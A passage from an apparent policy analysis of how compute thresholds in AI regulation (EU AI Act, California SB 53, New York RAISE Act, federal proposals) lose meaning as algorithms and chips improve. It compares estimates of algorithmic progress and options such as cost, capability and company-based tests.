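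He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research took more compute than it shows, but researchers working under a cap could have used their compute more carefully. Excluding the negligible cases, the compute used in the published experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations, and a given cap will block more innovations than it does now.

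Barnett's count also weights every innovation equally. Researchers could still have invented the transformer under a cap, but they would have gained less from it, because its advantage grows with scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods may have favoured large runs because developers expected compute to keep growing. Under a lasting cap on compute, people or AI systems might look instead for algorithms that work well in small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Barnett also considers this plausible, and it would make a cap less effective the longer it lasted.

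## How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A simple model shows what falling costs do to a fixed compute threshold. Suppose better methods divide the number of operations a capability needs by *g* every year. A capability that took *C* operations at the start then takes this many after *t* years:

operations needed = *C* / *g*^*t*

The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, 3.1 years before December 2026. The table applies the formula to a capability that would have taken exactly 10^26 operations when the order came out. The last column starts from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a training run of that size and assumes that the cost per operation fell by a factor of 1.49 each year.

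| *g* | Operations needed in December 2026 | Time for a tenfold fall | Cost of training in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 years | $2.4 million |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | $670,000 |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10^22 | 1 year | $16,000 |

If *g* is 2, reaching the capability still takes just over 10^25 operations, the European threshold. If *g* is 3, it takes about as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training run. If *g* is 10, it takes less than a hundredth of the threshold.

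The formula also works in reverse. A developer who stays just below 10^26 operations today can build a model that would have taken 3 × 10^27 operations in October 2023 if *g* is 3, or 1.3 × 10^29 if *g* is 10. Under a fixed threshold, the most capable model that the law exempts therefore gets stronger every year.

### The slower fall in the price of an operation

Cheaper operations let more developers pay for a run above the threshold. The rate of 1.49 in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which measures how much computing speed the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023. Speed per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200.

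Other measures give similar or lower rates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that computation per dollar will grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, because the leading chips get about 1.4 times faster each year but also more expensive. In the retraining of GPT-2, the price per operation fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, partly because of better software.

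Charts of chip prices can understate the gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares top speeds for 32-bit numbers, which have risen much less than speeds in the shorter formats that developers now use for training. It also includes only the purchase price, not the cost of electricity or cooling.

If the number of operations a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, a run of 10^26 operations becomes ten times cheaper in 5.8 years. At 1.3-fold a year, that takes almost nine years. If better methods cut the operations needed for a fixed capability threefold each year (*g* = 3), they alone make that capability ten times cheaper in 2.1 years. Most of the fall in its cost would then come from needing fewer operations.

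### Estimates from 3 to 60 a year

Published estimates of *g* vary so widely that the 2023 threshold could now be anywhere from 30 to more than 1,000 times too high for the same capability. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who co-wrote two of the main studies, has collected the estimates and added his own guess. The highest figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

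| Estimate | What it holds fixed | *g* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017–2023 | Error in predicting text, extrapolated from small models | Almost 4 | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Combined score on many tests | 6 | 2–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | The same | 10 | 2–400 |
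| Scher, median | Average score on ten tests | 16 | – |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57 | – |
| Anson Ho's overall guess | General capability | 10 | 2–50 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, with halving times of 6, 7.5 and 8 months, or factors of roughly 3 to 4 a year. Their agreement may be partly a coincidence, because they concern different quantities. One is for the compute needed to reach a given prediction error, another is Dario Amodei's guess about the cost of training, and the third comes from the price of running models.

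For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through these models gives the factor by which the compute needed for that score fell each year. For most scores the factor was between 6 and 30, but it was only 2 for one score and about 30,000 for another.

The figure of 30,000 is misleading because the list for that score starts with Grok 3, which xAI had trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. The gap came from xAI's heavy use of compute, not from improvements discovered that week. Ho gives a similar example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that month would give a rate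 of 5^12, or 244 million, a year.

A commenter objected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The median is more reliable because one extreme list hardly affects it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead uses a statistical model, which assumes that an AI model's capability score is *k* × log(compute) + *b*, where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by one point a year and a tenfold increase in compute is also worth one point, *g* is 10. If the tenfold increase is worth two points, *g* is only the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The estimate of *g* therefore depends heavily on *k*, which the study estimated from just 12 of Meta's Llama models.

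### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from which measure of performance they hold fixed. Test scores have improved faster than text prediction, partly because developers tune their models to the tests and partly because newer models reason at length before they answer. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counted only the compute used in its main training run, so some of the measured saving reflects a shift of compute from training to inference.

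In his example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to run, because it wrote many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

An estimate also depends on whether it includes the later stages of training. The factor of 3 from Ho and colleagues covers only the main run. Anthropic has informally put progress in the later stages at another factor of 3 a year, without explaining why. Multiplying the two gives 9, close to Ho's overall guess of 10. Another Epoch AI analysis provides some support for a large contribution from the later stages, since it found that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests.

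Training data is harder to separate from algorithms. Ho thinks better data, including text written by stronger models, may explain most of the progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, while Scher includes them because existing models will keep helping to train new ones. Including them makes sense for a compute threshold, but the part of *g* that comes from distillation is weak evidence of how fast the leaders advance.

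The rate of progress also depends on scale. The operations needed to match GPT-2 fell at most 45-fold in seven years, or a factor of 1.7 a year. At a factor of 10 a year, they would have fallen ten-million-fold. That rate would also imply that DeepSeek-V3's methods, six years after GPT-2's, were a million times as efficient, which Ho finds hard to believe. He suggests that much of the measured progress came from better data and from methods whose advantage grows with scale.

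High rates also become implausible over long periods. If the compute needed for a capability fell 60-fold each year, one that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take 3 × 10^20, about a third of the operations in GPT-2's original training run.

Scher distinguishes catch-up, in which others reach an existing capability with less compute, from progress at the frontier, where leading developers try to reach new capabilities. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs. The rate of catch-up also determines how soon the compute needed for an existing capability falls below a legal threshold.

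In December 2025 he predicted that a model trained with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations would score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. That would be a 20-fold reduction from the estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9. The commenter, who had called the method unreliable, predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. Magic's run used a similar amount, about 2 × 10^23 operations, but Magic compared how well models predict text, not their scores on this index.

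For a capability that leading models have recently reached, a *g* of 3 to 10 is a reasonable assumption for the next few years. The rate in the first year may well be higher.

### A sudden saving under a yearly review

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that progress over periods of several years was incremental and fairly smooth, which fits a constant *g*. Progress in language models fits a constant *g* less well if most of it came from a few large changes.

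Suppose a capability requires 10^26 operations to train, and this requirement stays the same for 18 months until a new method cuts it ninefold. Over two years, the requirement falls by an average factor of 3 a year. The table compares two regulators who each review the threshold once a year. One lowers it threefold every time, in line with the average. The other changes it only when tests show that the requirement has changed.

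| Month | Operations needed | Threshold lowered on schedule | Threshold lowered after tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 12 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 18 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

For six months, the regulator with a schedule covers models that lack the capability, and for the next six months it misses some that have it. The regulator who waits makes no mistakes for 18 months, but then has a threshold nine times too high for six months. If the new method had arrived the day after a review, the threshold would have been too high for a full year.

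These examples also assume that the regulator learns about the method immediately. Anthropic disclosed only in December 2026 that most of its models from that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A yearly review in November would have had to rely on outside estimates, some of which were several times too high.

More frequent reviews help when progress is steady. Heim and Koessler recommended that American officials check the threshold at least every couple of months. Even if *g* is 10, the requirement falls only 1.5-fold in two months. Frequent reviews also shorten the gap that follows a sudden change, but cannot prevent that gap.

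Regulators could also add a safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than current capabilities require, to allow for later improvements to already-trained models. The same margin would cover better training methods for 2.1 years at a *g* of 3 and for one year at a *g* of 10. A single improvement larger than tenfold would use it up immediately.

### How many models cross the threshold

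Over-coverage depends on developers' spending as well as chip prices. In May 2025 Epoch AI published a median forecast and two more extreme scenarios for how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations. It counted a model as notable if it set a record, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train or was historically important.

| By | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
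| 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

To make the forecast, Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run. In the median case, spending on hardware for that run triples each year, performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold and the run gets somewhat longer, so its compute grows about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then assumed that other runs would be spread below the largest one in roughly the same pattern as since 2010, and that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year.

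Growth in spending matters much more than cheaper chips in this forecast. Over 3.1 years, a budget that triples every year grows 30-fold, while performance per dollar, improving 1.3-fold a year, grows only 2.3-fold. With new hardware alone, the number of models above the threshold would therefore grow slowly.

The forecast counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models. The forecast also misses many non-notable models far below the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but considered only 156 of them notable.

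That lower level shows how quickly models above a fixed threshold become common. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, developers trained only two models above 10^23 operations in 2020, but released more than 40 in 2023. The same report projected that the leading models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if their compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model above 10^26 that Epoch AI identified was Grok 3, in February 2025.

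### Fewer very large runs than expected

The median forecast for 10^26 also appears to have been too high. By mid-2025 Epoch AI listed two models above that level, Grok 3 at about 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. It has since added Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and its page with data from July 2026 still lists that as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by July 2026, eight times the figure for Grok 4.

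In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guesses that three Anthropic models also belong in the count: Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5. That makes six candidates, some of them doubtful. OpenAI, Google and others do not publish their totals and may well have several more. A count of around ten at the end of 2026 would match the conservative scenario, while the median forecast was about 30. The evidence leans towards the lower figure but is too incomplete to be conclusive.

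*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives a shortage of chips as one of two reasons for the slowdown. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 of them. The company would have needed around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a main training run of that size before 2027.

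The other reason is that companies found cheaper ways to improve their models. Training a model to reason gave gains similar to those from a larger main run at a small fraction of the cost, and GPT-5 used less compute in its main run than GPT-4.5 had. Companies could therefore release stronger models without training larger ones, which slowed over-coverage but worsened under-coverage.

More models already exceed the European threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 33 models were above 10^25 operations, and it found another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Its estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the threshold at the end of 2028, which would require the count to grow 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year from 33.

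### The case for a falling threshold

People who agree on all these rates can still disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. If a law is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as harmful when stronger models exist.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett argues that under an international ban on training runs above a set size, governments must lower the limit if a dangerous model can be trained with fewer operations. Otherwise developers could train such models legally, or secretly on groups of chips too small for inspectors to watch.

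The strongest part of his argument is that missing a dangerous model is much harder to undo than listing a harmless one. A regulator can take a harmless model off the list, but once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that took 10,000 or more graphics chips to train can run on just a few.

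A falling threshold cannot work forever, though. A single chip with a top speed of 100 trillion operations per second, running at half speed for a year, performs 1.6 × 10^21 operations. Even if chips do not improve, a capability that took 10^26 operations would need only that many after about ten years if *g* is 3, and after less than five if *g* is 10. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at that point, so he wants the ban to come with limits on research into better algorithms.

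Long before then, the regulator would be covering a great many developers. If *g* is 10, a threshold that followed the capability from 2023 would now be at about 8 × 10^22 operations, which at least 324 models had probably exceeded by May 2025. Many of those models use older methods and would not have the capability.

### Defences that improve as well

How dangerous a model is depends on society's defences as well as on the model's abilities. Heim and Koessler therefore call the rate of algorithmic progress only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. If companies use a model to find and fix flaws in their software, an attacker with the same model finds fewer flaws to exploit. The threshold could then fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise.

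The simple model can include this effect. Suppose that each year it takes a model trained with *d* times as much compute, using the same methods, to do the same harm. The threshold should then change as follows:

threshold after *t* years = starting threshold × (*d* / *g*)^*t*

If *g* is 3 and *d* is 1.5, the threshold should halve each year instead of falling to a third. If *d* is also 3, the threshold should stay the same. But *d* is hard to measure and probably differs from one danger to another. Heim and Koessler say that AI could help attackers more than defenders, and that hostile groups could become more numerous or more willing to use it. In that case *d* would be below 1, and the threshold would have to fall faster than algorithms improve.

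They also expect regulators to learn from experience. Governments placed duties on large models because such models might be dangerous. If tests show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, raising it lets the regulator concentrate on larger ones.

### The case for a rising threshold

If a law aims at the most advanced models, its threshold should rise as those models grow. Heim and Koessler give the main reason, which is that models beyond the current frontier may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before or can easily predict. Officials may learn more from examining a few such models closely than from processing forms for hundreds of familiar ones. A rising threshold also keeps the law from applying to small companies and universities.

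Under this approach, older capabilities will still spread without supervision. But a regulator who learns early that the leading models can break into computer networks has perhaps a year or two to get others to prepare.

Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. In October 2023 that would have been about 2 × 10^24 operations, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25. Based on Grok 4, it would be 5 × 10^25 today. This threshold would have risen about 24-fold, while one tied to a fixed capability would have fallen 30-fold if *g* is 3.

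However, the largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the most capable model, so a threshold based on it can exclude better models. According to *Transformer*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If one company wasted compute on a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover competitors' better models trained with less compute than that.

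Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to adopt common limits based on prediction error and other measurements instead of compute. Developers would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, these limits would reflect improvements from better algorithms, but Kaplan points out that prediction error misses gains from reinforcement learning.

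In 2026, lowering the American threshold would serve both aims. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has proposed 10^25, according to 凤凰网. A tenfold cut would make up for 2.1 years of progress if *g* is 3. It would also cover more of the leading models, since several apparently took less than 10^26 operations to train. The aims conflict over the European threshold, which would have to fall to follow a fixed capability but rise about fivefold to stay at a tenth of the largest known run.

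## How laws define, count and update their thresholds

Whether a legal threshold keeps up with cheaper training depends on who may change it and which operations count toward it. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself and can regulate models below it. In California and New York, only the legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 operations, by passing a new law. DeepSeek-V3 and most of the open models that followed it are below all three thresholds.

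### What each law covers

The table compares the EU's AI Act with two American state laws, California's SB 53 (September 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this | The model is a "frontier model" | Same as California |
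| Extra test for the strictest duties | None | Company revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same as California |
| Power over models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | None | None |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |

Illinois also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its law is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), the same day as New York's law.

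In California and New York, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Only larger companies must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. New York can fine only the larger companies for breaking these rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

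The European threshold is more flexible than the American ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. The American laws allow neither, so California counts a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs.

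*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international frameworks by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state.

But the European standard rises over time, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The case for designating DeepSeek-V3 was strongest when the model was new and equalled a Meta model trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute. That case is weaker now that the leading models are far better, although DeepSeek-V3 is as capable as it was then. The same comparison might now let Meta rebut the presumption for its own model. The two powers therefore help a regulator keep track of the most advanced models, but they are less useful for identifying models that reach a fixed level of danger.

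### What counts as training compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final main training run. Legal totals include more, so a model can be over a threshold even if the published estimate is slightly under it.

The European count includes all computation meant to improve the model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). California and New York share a narrower definition that does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the computation used to generate it does not count.

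Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can decide a borderline case. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text. At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^24 operations. If training the new model takes another 9 × 10^24, the total under the European rules is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25. Without the synthetic data, the total would be just under it.

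The laws also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than fine-tuning normally takes.

California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a frontier model to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with a small amount of compute therefore seems to be exempt. The exemption would cover thousands of businesses that adapt existing models, but also anyone who uses little compute to train the safeguards out of an open-weight one. Because the definition counts compute that a developer intends to use, a company can become a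 frontier developer as soon as it starts a large training run.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission can amend the European threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that it issues itself but that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the AI Act mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change.

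California's process is slower. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Its page on the review does not announce any recommendation. If the report proposes a lower threshold, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 to adopt it would not take effect until January 2028.

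The law also requires the department to consider whether developers can work out before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour keeping some kind of compute threshold, but 10^25 meets them as well as 10^26 does. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of California's law, so California could end up adopting a federal threshold.

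The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California, which relies on recommendations, with New York, which gives regulators direct power to make rules. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, but the law does not mention a power to change the 10^26 threshold. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the legislature.

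### Three models below every threshold

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, so neither law covers it automatically. The European count also includes compute used for synthetic data and other extra work, but that would bring DeepSeek-V3 up to the threshold only if the extra work took twice as much compute as the main training.

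The second example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. Nearly all of them went into Alibaba's training of the original model, which DeepSeek then trained further on reasoning examples written by R1. The European count also includes the compute R1 used to write those examples. If there were 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, this would add about 3 × 10^20 operations, which makes no practical difference. Adding all the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, would bring the total to only about 7 × 10^24.

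The choice of counting rule would matter more with a stronger teacher. If a student's total included the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train its teacher, even the smallest student would exceed both thresholds. The European wording covers generating the data but does not mention training the model that generates it.

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own training compute cost more than $5 million. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would have been exempt because the model it was distilled from was not a frontier model. But the clause might have covered Claude Opus 4.8, if Vladimir Nesov is right that it learned partly from a larger Anthropic model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

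Even with the clause, most duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so a startup that distilled a competitor's model for $6 million would have had none of these duties. The clause would mainly have stopped large companies from escaping the law with their own smaller models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. The amended law no longer includes the clause.

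Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in 4-bit numbers, using about 6.6 × 10^24 operations in the main run. That is also below both thresholds, and using longer numbers would not have changed this, since no current law weights operations by the length of the numbers.

All three models may still have lighter duties in Europe, such as technical documentation, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat language models above 10^23 operations as general-purpose models. Open models can be exempt from some of these duties.

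### Federal proposals

The United States has had no federal compute threshold since President Trump revoked President Biden's order. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary programme in which companies can give the government access to models before release (CSIS). The order that created the programme set no compute figure for the models it covers and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

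Two proposed federal thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, while a bill that Anthropic wrote and circulated in Congress uses 10^25. Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model, and the company promised changes (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Other bills were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law.

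### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) set out the idea behind the lower number. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

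David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. In October he warned that Anthropic's bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that compliance costs would burden smaller developers more than large companies, which could protect the large ones from competition. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reports these remarks, puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

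That comparison looks much weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models trained in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. For those models, a threshold of 10^25 is too low to mark the frontier, but by less than a factor of ten, and a threshold of 10^26 is too high to cover them.

Sacks has a better point about cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and the price is falling. Many startups can raise that much, so a law that relied on compute alone would soon apply to companies with a few dozen employees. The company-size test in Anthropic's framework largely addresses this concern, because it would exempt a startup with little revenue and a modest research budget. The word "eventually" is still fair, because some startups will grow past $500 million in revenue, but by then they can afford to write a safety framework.

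Because of the exemption, a small company that trains a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under Anthropic's framework. Neither would any developer whose models all stay below 10^25 operations, as DeepSeek-V3 did. A lower threshold would cover more of the leading companies' models, but it would do much less about capabilities that others can reproduce cheaply.

### Changing the threshold regularly

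A law could lower its threshold automatically, for example by a factor of 3 each year. Developers could then plan ahead, and no official would have to decide on each reduction. But legislators would need to know the right rate in advance, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The law might miss many dangerous models if the threshold fell too slowly, or cover hundreds of harmless ones if it fell too fast.

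An agency could instead choose the number and respond to new evidence. California almost adopted this approach in a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have set the threshold at 10^26 until the end of 2026, then allowed a state agency to change it. If the agency did nothing, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

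The main objection is that unelected officials would decide which companies the law applies to. They could lower the threshold to reach a company they disliked, or leave it unchanged under pressure from industry. Anthropic, which supports some rulemaking of this kind, wants procedural rules and court review to limit the agency's discretion.

Frequent changes also make planning harder. A developer could begin a run just below the threshold and exceed a new, lower one before the run ends. A simple solution is to apply the threshold in force when training starts. SB 1047 similarly required developers to calculate a run's cost from cloud prices at the start of training.

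### A threshold in money

SB 1047 would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For a model made by fine-tuning an already covered one, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation. New York's law also required a cost above $100 million until the 2026 amendments removed that condition.

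A cost test is a good answer to Sacks's concern because it protects small companies better than a compute threshold does. If operations become ten times cheaper, a startup can buy ten times as many on the same budget, but it still cannot spend $100 million.

A cost limit is a poor way to track danger because both cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken it. If the operations needed for a capability fall threefold a year and each operation becomes 1.49 times cheaper a year, a capability that cost $100 million to train in October 2023 would cost about $1 million in December 2026. The model would then be at about a hundredth of a $100 million cost limit, but about a thirtieth of a matching compute threshold.

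SB 1047 could by now have covered several models or almost none, depending on which price per operation the developer could reasonably defend in applying its cost test. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million in October 2023 and prices fell at that rate, they would now cost about $20 million. A run would then need about 5 × 10^26 operations, as many as Grok 4 took, to reach the $100 million threshold, so the test might exempt most of the largest models. At DeepSeek-V3's higher price per operation, 10^26 operations would cost $170 million, and the test would exempt no model that the compute threshold covers.

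Number formats would matter too. A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations might cost $170 million in 16-bit numbers. If 4-bit numbers made the training 2.8 times as fast, the cost would fall to about $61 million. The model would have almost the same capabilities, but the law would no longer cover it.

### Testing what models can do

A law could define the covered models by what they can do, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, rather than by their training compute. This threshold would not become outdated when training got cheaper. The same test would apply to DeepSeek-V3, a distilled model, a model trained in 4 bits and a model trained with 10^27 operations.

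The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Anthropic recommends starting with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, but thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

It is hard to decide which models to test. Requiring every developer to run full tests for biological and cyber risks on every model would burden small companies much more than a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would. If the law required only some developers to run these tests, it would need a way of choosing them that takes little effort.

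Tests also come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. In addition, abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, early models in GPT-3's development could do almost no arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come partly from how tests are scored, since an answer that is nearly right gets no credit. But a regulator would still face sudden jumps if the dangerous task were one that a model either completes or fails.

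The law would also have to specify how much reasoning a model may use during a test, because a model like DeepSeek V4 Flash could fail at low effort and pass at maximum effort.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Another option is to regulate the largest AI companies and apply the rules to everything they build. A company could not then avoid its duties by keeping a model below 10^26 operations or by distilling a smaller one. The rules would cover all Claude models, for instance, including those trained with less compute than the American threshold. Anthropic's framework partly takes this approach. It uses compute and money to determine which companies are covered, but each company's regular risk report would have to cover all the models it offers to the public, plus any much riskier ones it uses internally.

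New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, then replaced that test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Revenue is easy to check, and both states count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a corporation cannot avoid the test by using a small subsidiary. But a new company that raises billions of dollars and trains a leading model before it sells anything would not count as a large developer in either state. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover it.

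A company-based law works only as long as dangerous models come from large companies. Magic's model and s1 show how much a small team can do with at most $500,000 of computing time, though neither is known to be dangerous. If a dangerous capability became that cheap, the law would cover the first companies to develop it but not the many smaller ones that could copy it.

### Compute as a first filter

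Heim and Koessler argue that compute should be used only to identify which models deserve a closer look, and that the developer's obligations should then depend on tests and other evidence. This keeps the practical advantages of compute without treating it as an exact measure of risk. The Institute for Law & AI's article takes the same position and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold.

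A company planning a run above the threshold would notify the regulator, secure the model during training, and then test it for dangerous capabilities. If the tests found any, the company would need stronger safeguards or outside audits; otherwise, few further duties would apply.

European law is fairly close to this, because a developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most capable. California's law is less close. A large company that crosses the compute threshold must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic. But the company sets those capability thresholds itself, and there is no procedure for exempting a weak model from the law's basic duties.

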